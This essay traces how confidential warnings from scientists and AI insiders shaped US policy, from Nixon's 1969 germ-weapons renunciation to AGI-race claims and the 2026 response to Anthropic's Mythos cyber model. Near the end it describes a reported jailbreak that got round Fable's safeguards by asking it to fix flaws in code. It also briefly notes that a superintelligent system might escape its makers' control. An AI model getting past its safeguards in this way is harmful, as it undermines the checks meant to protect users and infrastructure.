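In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Meselson told the senators that the likely cause was VX, a nerve agent that an aircraft had sprayed in a test about 30 miles away. American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam also fed public anger. Laird's memorandum is good evidence that such criticism, or the expectation of it, brought about the review. But the criticism doesn't explain the result, because Nixon kept the weapons that had caused most of it.

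| Weapon | Source of public anger | Nixon's decision in November 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons | General unease, which the Vietnam War increased | Renounce them and dispose of the stocks |
| Nerve gas | The dead sheep in Utah | Keep it, but never use it first |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Their use in Vietnam | Exempt them from the promise |

The low military value of germ weapons explains this pattern better. A new weapon was not adopted unless one of the armed services wanted to buy it, and Meselson says Fort Detrick had great trouble finding a buyer. Commanders needed to know how many aircraft to send, which depended on how many germs it took to infect a person. The army had an accurate figure for tularemia, or rabbit fever, because hundreds of Seventh-day Adventist conscientious objectors had let themselves be infected and then treated.

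Meselson may exaggerate the military's indifference to germ weapons. He doubts that any became standard equipment, but Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes bomblets and spray tanks filled with several agents and stored at an Arkansas arsenal. Time's *Defense* reported that Nixon had rebuffed the generals, who said they needed such weapons to match the Soviet Union. Mauroni, a former army chemical officer, still thinks that chemical and biological weapons gave commanders an option between conventional and nuclear war. His argument is fair for nerve gas, which kills within minutes, but weaker for germs, which take days.

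Meselson's advice therefore probably mattered less as a warning than as a reason to give up germ weapons without seeming to weaken the country. The science advisers and Laird might have reached the same result without him, and the British draft treaty was forcing the US government to take a position anyway.

The archive's list for 1969 shows that, besides giving confidential advice, he wrote to journalists, campaigners and members of Congress. In the two weeks before Nixon's announcement, eight senators wrote to him about a conference on the subject. He did try to keep the appeal of germ weapons private. He says that a person who had never considered them might hear a warning and find the idea interesting. Al-Zawahiri later reported that this had happened at al-Qaeda. His own advice is to "keep it quiet", but he didn't always follow it. In January 1970 he let the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*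 print his closed testimony, including the remark that biological weapons held advantages for small, poor countries.

### The side that did not stop

The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the factories, Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons but dropped its opposition in 1971. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. On 10 April 1972, they and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling the weapons. It came into force in March 1975.

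At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev had approved a huge expansion of its own programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated ever undertaken. Its scientists used genetic engineering to look for strains more useful to an army than natural ones. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Moscow admitted to the programme only in 1992.

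Moscow may not have believed that the Americans had stopped. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, think American intelligence helped to mislead Moscow. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their view that false stories about a secret American programme "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. One source of these stories was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military-intelligence general who was secretly working for the FBI and the CIA. If Leitenberg and Zilinskas are right, American intelligence was undermining a policy of restraint that another part of the US government had just adopted.

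Wampler adds other grounds for suspicion, including that some offensive research was permitted and that the CIA kept a small store of anthrax, smallpox and other agents in violation of Nixon's ban. But the CIA's store was revealed in 1975, so it can't explain a decision made in 1971, though it may have helped Soviet officials justify continuing.

Disbelief probably explains only part of the Soviet expansion. The programme dated from the 1920s, and National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* attributes the expansion to powerful new biotechnologies. CISSM gives a small group of scientists much of the responsibility for keeping the programme going. Former members of the programme credit one of these scientists, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, with persuading the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, which also brought Soviet biology badly needed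 money. Confidential scientific advice thus helped to end the US programme and enlarge the Soviet one within about two years.

By Meselson's reasoning, the Soviet Union should also have stopped, since it had nuclear weapons too. He repeats a defence of treaties without inspection that he heard from a former Soviet negotiator, which is that when a committee discusses whether to cheat, somebody from the foreign ministry will ask what happens if the other side finds out. If anyone in Moscow asked this, it didn't stop the Soviet Union from cheating.

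In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a competitor is more willing to stop if each side can see what the other is doing, and this may be what was missing. Nixon's announcement was public, but Soviet inspectors could not visit Fort Detrick, and the spies the Soviet Union relied on were passing it lies. Americans could not see inside Soviet laboratories either.

The United States could tolerate stopping while the Soviet Union continued, because Soviet anthrax did not weaken American nuclear forces. The Soviet programme did harm people who lived near its plants. The world was probably still safer than it would have been with two large programmes, unless the false stories expanded the Soviet programme by more than Nixon cut the American one. It is harder to tell whether the renunciation discouraged poorer countries from seeking biological weapons, as Meselson had hoped. Iraq made anthrax and botulinum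 weapons in the 1980s, and nobody can count the governments that considered such weapons and decided against them.

### What Meselson had that the atomic scientists lacked

Meselson was a friend of the man running the review, who had asked for his advice and could ask again. By contrast, Bohr saw Roosevelt and Churchill only once each, and Szilard's petition ended up in a file. Meselson doubts that he could have succeeded without that friendship, and says that even a very distinguished person can't easily "go to the top".

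Meselson's argument also required less of officials than Bohr's. Bohr's plan depended on Stalin's cooperation, whereas Meselson said that the United States would gain by stopping whatever Moscow did. In the terms of RAND's model of a race, he was arguing that winning had almost no value to a country that already had nuclear weapons.

But access and an appeal to national interest can't fully explain why the advice worked. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had an official channel to the government, and most of them also argued that the existing arsenal was enough, but they lost. The Joint Chiefs had badly wanted the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had just tested an atomic one. In 1969, by contrast, the defence secretary had asked for the review and was willing to give up germ weapons. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that officials accept advice to hold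 back most readily when their own commanders have little use for the weapon.

The engineer whose model can break into power grids could make Meselson's argument, because such a model may one day be cheap to copy and would then help weaker states most. But she would have more trouble than he did finding a general who didn't want the weapon.

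## Claims about a rival's AGI programme made to US officials, 2017–2025

Military leaders may decide they want a weapon they could do without if they hear that a rival is building it. From 2017, people inside and around the AI industry told the US government that China was racing to build AGI, or soon would be. Some wanted money and others wanted better security. They offered very little evidence about China, and officials did not always ask for it.

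### Altman's Chinese Manhattan Project

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in The New Yorker. Part of it concerns his meetings with American intelligence officials from 2017. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Altman repeatedly told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When they asked how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things." He promised proof but never provided it, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*.

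Officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project. One of them told The New Yorker, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." That official is anonymous and was judging Altman's motives, which are hard to know. Altman may have believed a garbled version of something real. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and people could have exaggerated it into a crash programme as they passed the news on. But the plan reads like industrial policy, with targets for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, and for accompanying laws and ethical rules.

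OpenAI does not seem to have received the billions from the US government. Its first billion-dollar investment came from Microsoft in 2019. According to The Decoder, Altman has since said that the company has not asked for direct government guarantees and that public funding should support the whole industry. He was talking about paying for data centres and chip factories, so this doesn't settle what he asked for in 2017.

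Einstein had offered Roosevelt a few clues about German uranium, and the US government never properly tested them. This time somebody did check, which probably helped prevent an acceleration based on a rumour. The episode may also have made it harder for honest insiders to be believed. An official who has heard about a danger from a man who wanted billions will reasonably suspect the next person who calls. The engineer with the power-grid model is less open to that suspicion because she wants no money.

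### The "countries plan"

Also in 2017, OpenAI's leaders discussed getting money from several governments at once. Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser, had proposed ways to avoid an arms race, including an international body to cooperate on AI safety. But Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly suggested playing world powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Hedley summed up Brockman's reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?"

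Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund OpenAI, which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". OpenAI would have charged each government for protection against coming second in the race, while making that outcome more likely by dealing with the others.

OpenAI calls this description ridiculous. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* quotes the company as saying that people at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time and that the plan was popular with executives. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that one defence he heard was that OpenAI had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not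 selling it.

The story circulated well before the New Yorker article. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had heard "from multiple people" about a plan for a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments, as Al-Sibai reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. He joined the company years after the discussions, so his account is hearsay and may come from the same people who later spoke to The New Yorker. Clark and Hedley, who were there, are better witnesses.

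A junior researcher who attended one of the meetings remembers thinking the plan was "completely fucking insane". Executives dropped it after employees talked about quitting. Hedley says Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the objection that the plan might cause a war between great powers.

If that is right, insiders stopped a scheme to speed up a race between states, and did so without telling any officials. They could do this because OpenAI was then a small laboratory that depended on a few dozen people it could hardly replace. An engineer at a company with thousands of staff has less leverage, unless many colleagues would leave with her.

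### Aschenbrenner's memo and essay

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, whose job was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo about the company's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to protect against foreign theft of its algorithmic secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

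He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that the colleagues and managers who first read the memo mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later the company had what he describes as a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board pressed the company's leaders about security, which made them unhappy, and HR gave him a formal warning. He says someone in HR told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

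OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, officially for a leak. He had shared a document about safety and security planning with three outside researchers, and the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for superalignment, so the date was effectively public. By his account, managers said the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than given another warning. They also complained that he had told someone at a think tank that AGI would become a government project.

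This account comes from the fired employee. OpenAI did not answer when Transformer asked about it for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, and elsewhere it said only that it disagreed with his description of its work. But his account is detailed, and he turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he would not sign the agreement that came with it. He had raised a danger with managers and then with the board, as insiders are told to do, and this seems to have contributed to his firing.

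He then published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects it to be closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to formal nationalisation. He also expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", Congress to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

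He forecasts that officials will change their minds when they see the first terrifying demonstrations of what AI can do. His two examples are helping novices make biological weapons and "autonomously hacking critical systems", and the engineer's power-grid model would count as the second. He expects officials who see such demonstrations to conclude that AI is a decisive military technology, but not that training should stop.

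Aschenbrenner mainly predicts that The Project, as he calls it, will happen, but he also thinks it is the only sane option. He doesn't want private chief executives to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also argues that competing companies would risk too much by giving up part of their lead to work on safety, whereas a single project with a clear lead could delay a training run by three months if its tests looked worrying. He admits he is not confident that a government would handle such decisions well.

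His main argument is about security. He thinks that no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its model weights, and that this alone is nearly enough to require a government project. He also thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in American labs may well trigger that project. So even a modest warning from an insider, such as a memo asking a company to improve its security, can become an argument for state control once people in Washington take it up.

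The essay compares the future of AI with Szilard's experience of being ignored until the evidence for a bomb became too strong to dismiss. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss how small the German project turned out to be. The rival programme he describes is also a guess. He writes that China will probably "have taken notice and launched a formidable AGI effort" by the time the US government takes AGI seriously.

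*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, also questions the Manhattan Project analogy. If AGI is a general input that thousands of industries combine with their own tools, a government can keep AGI's military uses secret without controlling everyone who produces it. Most military technologies are like this, and the atomic bomb is the exception. I would add Aschenbrenner's own example of Boeing, which built bombers for the air force and sold airliners to everyone else.

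By October 2025 Aschenbrenner was running a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion that invests in the AI boom. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics thought his ideas were well presented but not new, while some investors credited him with unusual foresight. He started the fund after writing the essay, so it is weak evidence of why he wrote it, but he now stands to gain if others come to share his forecast.

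### From licences to a national project

The State Department had already commissioned a study of these dangers in late 2022, under a $250,000 contract with Gladstone AI, a small American firm run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. Their *Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI* came out in March 2024 and drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including government employees and staff at the leading AI companies. Many of the company staff spoke anonymously, and worried people may have been more willing to talk, so readers can't tell how typical their fears were.

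The Action Plan compared the arrival of AGI with that of nuclear weapons, but it mainly recommended restraint. It proposed a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, a new federal agency to license training below that limit, tighter controls on chip exports and, eventually, safeguards in international law. Congress neither enacted the limit nor created the agency.

In April 2025 the brothers published *America's Superintelligence Project* after consulting more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and former special-forces soldiers. They now asked what a national project to build superintelligence would need. They found that existing American data centres were badly exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage, and argued that such a project would need sites designed for security from the start, fewer Chinese components, a way to contain the AI itself, and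 checks on whoever commanded it.

Within 13 months, the brothers had used the same warning to support first a proposal to restrict companies and then something close to a specification for a state programme. They may not have changed their minds about the danger. A licensing agency had little chance under President Trump, and advisers tend to write about what their readers might do.

### The commission's first recommendation

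The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. In its first recommendation, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was then an adviser to the head of Palantir, a company that sells software to the American military.

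The 793-page report gives no evidence for Helberg's claim. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, each time to recommend that the United States race to build it. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's statement that the United States and China are "neck and neck", but that sentence is about emerging technologies in general, where the leader varies by technology. The commission gave its readers no reason to think that China was running a secret AGI programme, though it could be running one that no public report would describe.

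The report also shows signs that nobody who knew the technology well had read a draft. It refers to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI a model. It defines AGI both as at least as good as people at everything and as better than the sharpest minds at every task, so Congress could not have known when the programme had succeeded. These mistakes don't make the recommendation wrong, but they do suggest that officials can become convinced of AI's importance while knowing little about it. An insider who explained what current models could not do might have been as useful to the commission as one who raised the alarm.

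Chinese leaders' public statements did not support the commission's claim. In July 2024 the Communist Party called for a system to oversee AI safety. Three days before the commission's report, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such statements are weak evidence because leaders have obvious reasons to sound cooperative, but the commission had no stronger evidence for its claim.

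Research in 2025 mostly contradicted the commission. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that Beijing prioritises long-term development, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 fits this reading. It aims to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services, and to reach 90% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2030.

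Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI. The founder of DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, has said AGI is his goal, and the head of Alibaba has said much the same. A government can also take over a company's project quite quickly. The fairest reading is that Chinese firms were trying to build AGI, while the state was mainly interested in using AI, which falls far short of a Manhattan Project.

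### What Washington and Beijing did

By the end of 2025 Congress had not created the programme, but the Trump administration had described AI development as a race and adopted some of the measures that would help to win it. On the administration's first full day, Altman stood beside the president to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres. That summer the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's contract was worth a small fraction of the billions Altman had reportedly sought.

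In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools built on the Energy Department's supercomputers and data. His order compares the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but its aim is faster science, not AGI. In December, a year after the commission had said there was a race to build AGI, Trump signed a defence act in which Congress required the Pentagon to form a committee to study AGI and what rivals were doing about it.

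In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China must become self-reliant in AI chips and software, and warned of unprecedented risks. In July the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither statement should be read as an answer to the commission. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which was reason enough for China to want its own. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether talk of an American Manhattan Project changed its private plans.

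The essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races* points out that the United States would probably win if it were the only country racing, but that by racing it might create the contest it feared. It then asks what the winner should do with a lead of a year or two while everyone else catches up. Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the lead to make AI safe and then enforce a ban on its spread to hostile states. Other nuclear powers would have to accept this for the plan to work.

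### Does alarm lead to weapons or to rules?

People who expect a military response can argue that once officials believe a technology could decide a war, responsibility for it passes to the departments that prepare for wars. Those departments have large budgets, are used to secrecy, and have the job of working out what an enemy might do with the same technology. Anybody who proposes a pause then has to show that the enemy will pause too. By this stage officials are discussing who will get the technology first, even though the insider may have been talking about a model that its own developers can't control.

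*The Manhattan Trap* accepts the premises of this reasoning but rejects its conclusion. A state has a motive to race if governments understand that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that understands this also has a strong motive to stop the leader before it finishes, by force if necessary. A system powerful enough to defeat every other country might also escape its makers' control or give a few people unchecked power at home. The argument is strongest for officials who believe the most dramatic claims about AI, since those who expect only a modest advantage have less to fear from racing as well as less to gain.

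Alarm has led some people in the industry to advise against a crash programme. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* quotes their objection that such a project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance". They thought China might respond with a cyberattack. All three took AI as seriously as the commission did, so believing AI is important doesn't by itself commit anyone to a race.

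Governments have also responded to warnings about AI with regulation, which the Biden administration combined with military use. Altman, whose alleged message in 2017 was about China, often visited the Biden White House to ask for heavier regulation, and former officials told Farrow and Marantz that he thought the executive order of October 2023 did not go far enough. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report their safety tests of the largest models. A year later, Biden issued a memorandum that told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and gave a civilian institute the job of testing models for danger.

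The rules were easier to undo than the military contracts. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order after less than 15 months, while the contracts multiplied. One change of president over a short period can't show that regulation always loses out, but an insider who hopes for restraint should still care whether officials can write it into law, as well as whether those in office are sympathetic.

A treaty would be harder to revoke, but two governments would have to be alarmed enough to sign it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal in which the United States and China would license all sales of advanced AI chips and send inspectors to each other's factories. The planners estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because data centres the size of small cities are difficult to hide. Even if that figure is right, China would have to want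 the deal, and a confidential report to Washington doesn't give it a reason to.

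## Anthropic's warning about Mythos and the US government's response, April–July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest Claude model could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave some government agencies access to the model, so US officials could check the warning. Anthropic was also suing the US government, and the dispute affected much of what followed.

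### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

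Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave up most of the limits but kept those two. In emails to a senior Pentagon official, he explained that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. The emails were part of a contract negotiation and also a confidential report on how the model could fail. On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree and said that if it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

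Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within a week the Pentagon had applied the label, which it had never used against an American company before. The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and struck the label down in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them. The Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. But the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the parallel label on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic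 might alter Claude to stop it from doing military work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

### A warning that was public and private at once

The day before the appeals court's first ruling, Anthropic published *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It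 did nearly all of this without human guidance.

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos generally. It gave access to 11 large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. On the day of the announcement, a few people gained access without permission, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

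Officials heard about the model before the public did. Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reports an Anthropic official's statement that the company had briefed senior people across the government on Mythos's full offensive and defensive capabilities. Those briefed included staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, and at the government's centre for testing AI. Because the briefings and the announcement came so close together, nobody outside government can tell which of them influenced officials. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a purely confidential report would have done.

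Anthropic also had a commercial interest in Mythos. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. In May investors valued the company at $965 billion, and it was preparing to list its shares. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, an administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and said it was using the model to win friends in government.

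Anthropic's warning held up, even though the company had a commercial motive for it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found it a "step up" from earlier models. Even David Sacks, who often accuses Anthropic of scaring people, said the cyber danger was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Anthropic gave officials the model itself, whereas Altman never gave them proof of the Chinese AGI project he alleged.

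But the announcement also contained an argument for racing. Anthropic wrote that the new capabilities were another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Officials who might have reached that conclusion on their own could now cite the company that had reported the danger.

### Officials ask for the model

The first responses were mostly defensive. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting and warned them about Mythos. Despite Trump's February ban, civilian agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. One administration official told Axios that the Department of Energy cared little about the Pentagon's quarrel because it was worried about "the Chinese attacking the energy grid". The engineer feared the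 same danger, and the department responded much as she would have hoped.

On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access*, 2026). By the end of the month, White House staff were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain label. A source described the effort as a way to "save face and bring em back in" (Axios, *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*).

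At the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations. The Next Web reported that officials feared misuse and thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve about 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The second reason puts the government's use ahead of that of 70 organisations that wanted to look for holes in their own systems. Anthropic denied the shortage, telling Axios for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that "Compute is not a constraint". It added 150 organisations on 2 June, so the objection probably delayed the expansion by about five weeks at most.

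### What the NSA did with Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, was among the agencies already using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose lawyers were telling judges that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, published within days of the White House meeting, based its report on two unnamed sources and did not establish how the agency was using the model. Other organisations with access were mostly using it to scan their own systems.

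In early June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, according to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). Nobody has established whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set the model up.

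Many outlets repeated this story, sometimes with more certainty than the evidence supports. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* names China and Iran as targets, but the article says only that the NSA could use Mythos against them. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) notes that any offensive missions are unconfirmed. All these articles rely on the same anonymous sources, so they should be counted as one report.

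Militarisation is therefore likely but unproven. The warning alone would be hard to blame for it, since the Pentagon's terms already allowed offensive cyber work with Claude before Mythos existed. Still, Anthropic had briefed officials on what the model could do in an attack, and it reportedly sent staff to help.

Outsiders would learn more from what the NSA does with the flaws it finds than from who its targets are. The same software often runs on both American and foreign machines, so an agency that finds a flaw in an adversary's network may have found one at home. It can tell the software's maker, who will fix the flaw for everyone, or keep it secret and exploit it. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov that she expected "a real equity conversation" about this choice, and agencies are known to hoard flaws for later use. No public record shows whether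 the NSA reported most of the flaws Mythos found. If it did, its use of the model was largely mitigation. If it kept most of them secret, the warning also led to suppression, because people who could have fixed their software never heard about the flaws.

### One order dropped and another signed

The White House had also been preparing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but cancelled the event because he didn't like the text. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

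He signed a narrower version on 2 June without a ceremony. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of the order, number 14409. It works in four steps:

- Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
- The director of the NSA, after consulting other agencies, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
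- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure before a wider release.

The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. These mitigation measures resemble the scheme that *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposed two years earlier. But developers can decline to take part, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

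Race dynamics explain much of that weakness. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks secured the 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary, although others in the discussions wanted it to be compulsory. Sacks had said in April that the danger was real. He and Trump accepted the warning but still chose the lighter response. In this case, the fear of losing a lead weakened a safeguard, though it did not start a crash programme.

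Putting the NSA in charge also has drawbacks. Biden had chosen a civilian institute to judge how dangerous a model is. An intelligence agency that may want to use the model's abilities now does this, and shares its findings with developers "as appropriate". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government could use this discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. But few civilian agencies can match the NSA's expertise in cyberattacks, and openly published test results could help attackers.

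The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises two practical problems. Federal computer systems that hold details of the most dangerous models become a target for spies, which is the risk confidential reporting was supposed to avoid. On 9 July, a week after the deadline for the clearinghouse, it was still unclear how the government would pay for it.

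### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is about using AI rather than guarding against it. It told military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". It gave them 120 days to change how they buy AI, so that they would no longer have worse models than the public, and asked for a plan to build secure computing centres for the next generation of systems. It also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says this update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

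The new memorandum is the clearest militarisation in the sequence, but the warning about Mythos probably did not cause most of it. Hegseth had already demanded "any lawful use" in January, and in March the administration published a cyber strategy that covered attack as well as defence, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Biden's 2024 memorandum, which the new one replaced, had also pushed for faster adoption. Several of the new provisions seem to come from the quarrel over Claude. The new memorandum said no company should be able to block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, and told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violated the policy.

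Mythos may still have made the memorandum more urgent. The public couldn't use this powerful model, and the government had nearly shut itself out of it, which illustrated well the problem the memorandum was meant to solve. That would be acceleration, but mainly of adoption, since the memorandum did not order a faster programme to build AGI.

### Eighteen days of export controls

By June, Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5, to selected users and a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

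Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic believed somebody had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said this had turned up only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other companies' models could also find. If Anthropic is right about the cause, a confidential report led to the most forceful restriction of these months. But the government published neither the report nor its reasoning, so outsiders can't judge whether officials had stopped a real danger or misunderstood a trivial one.

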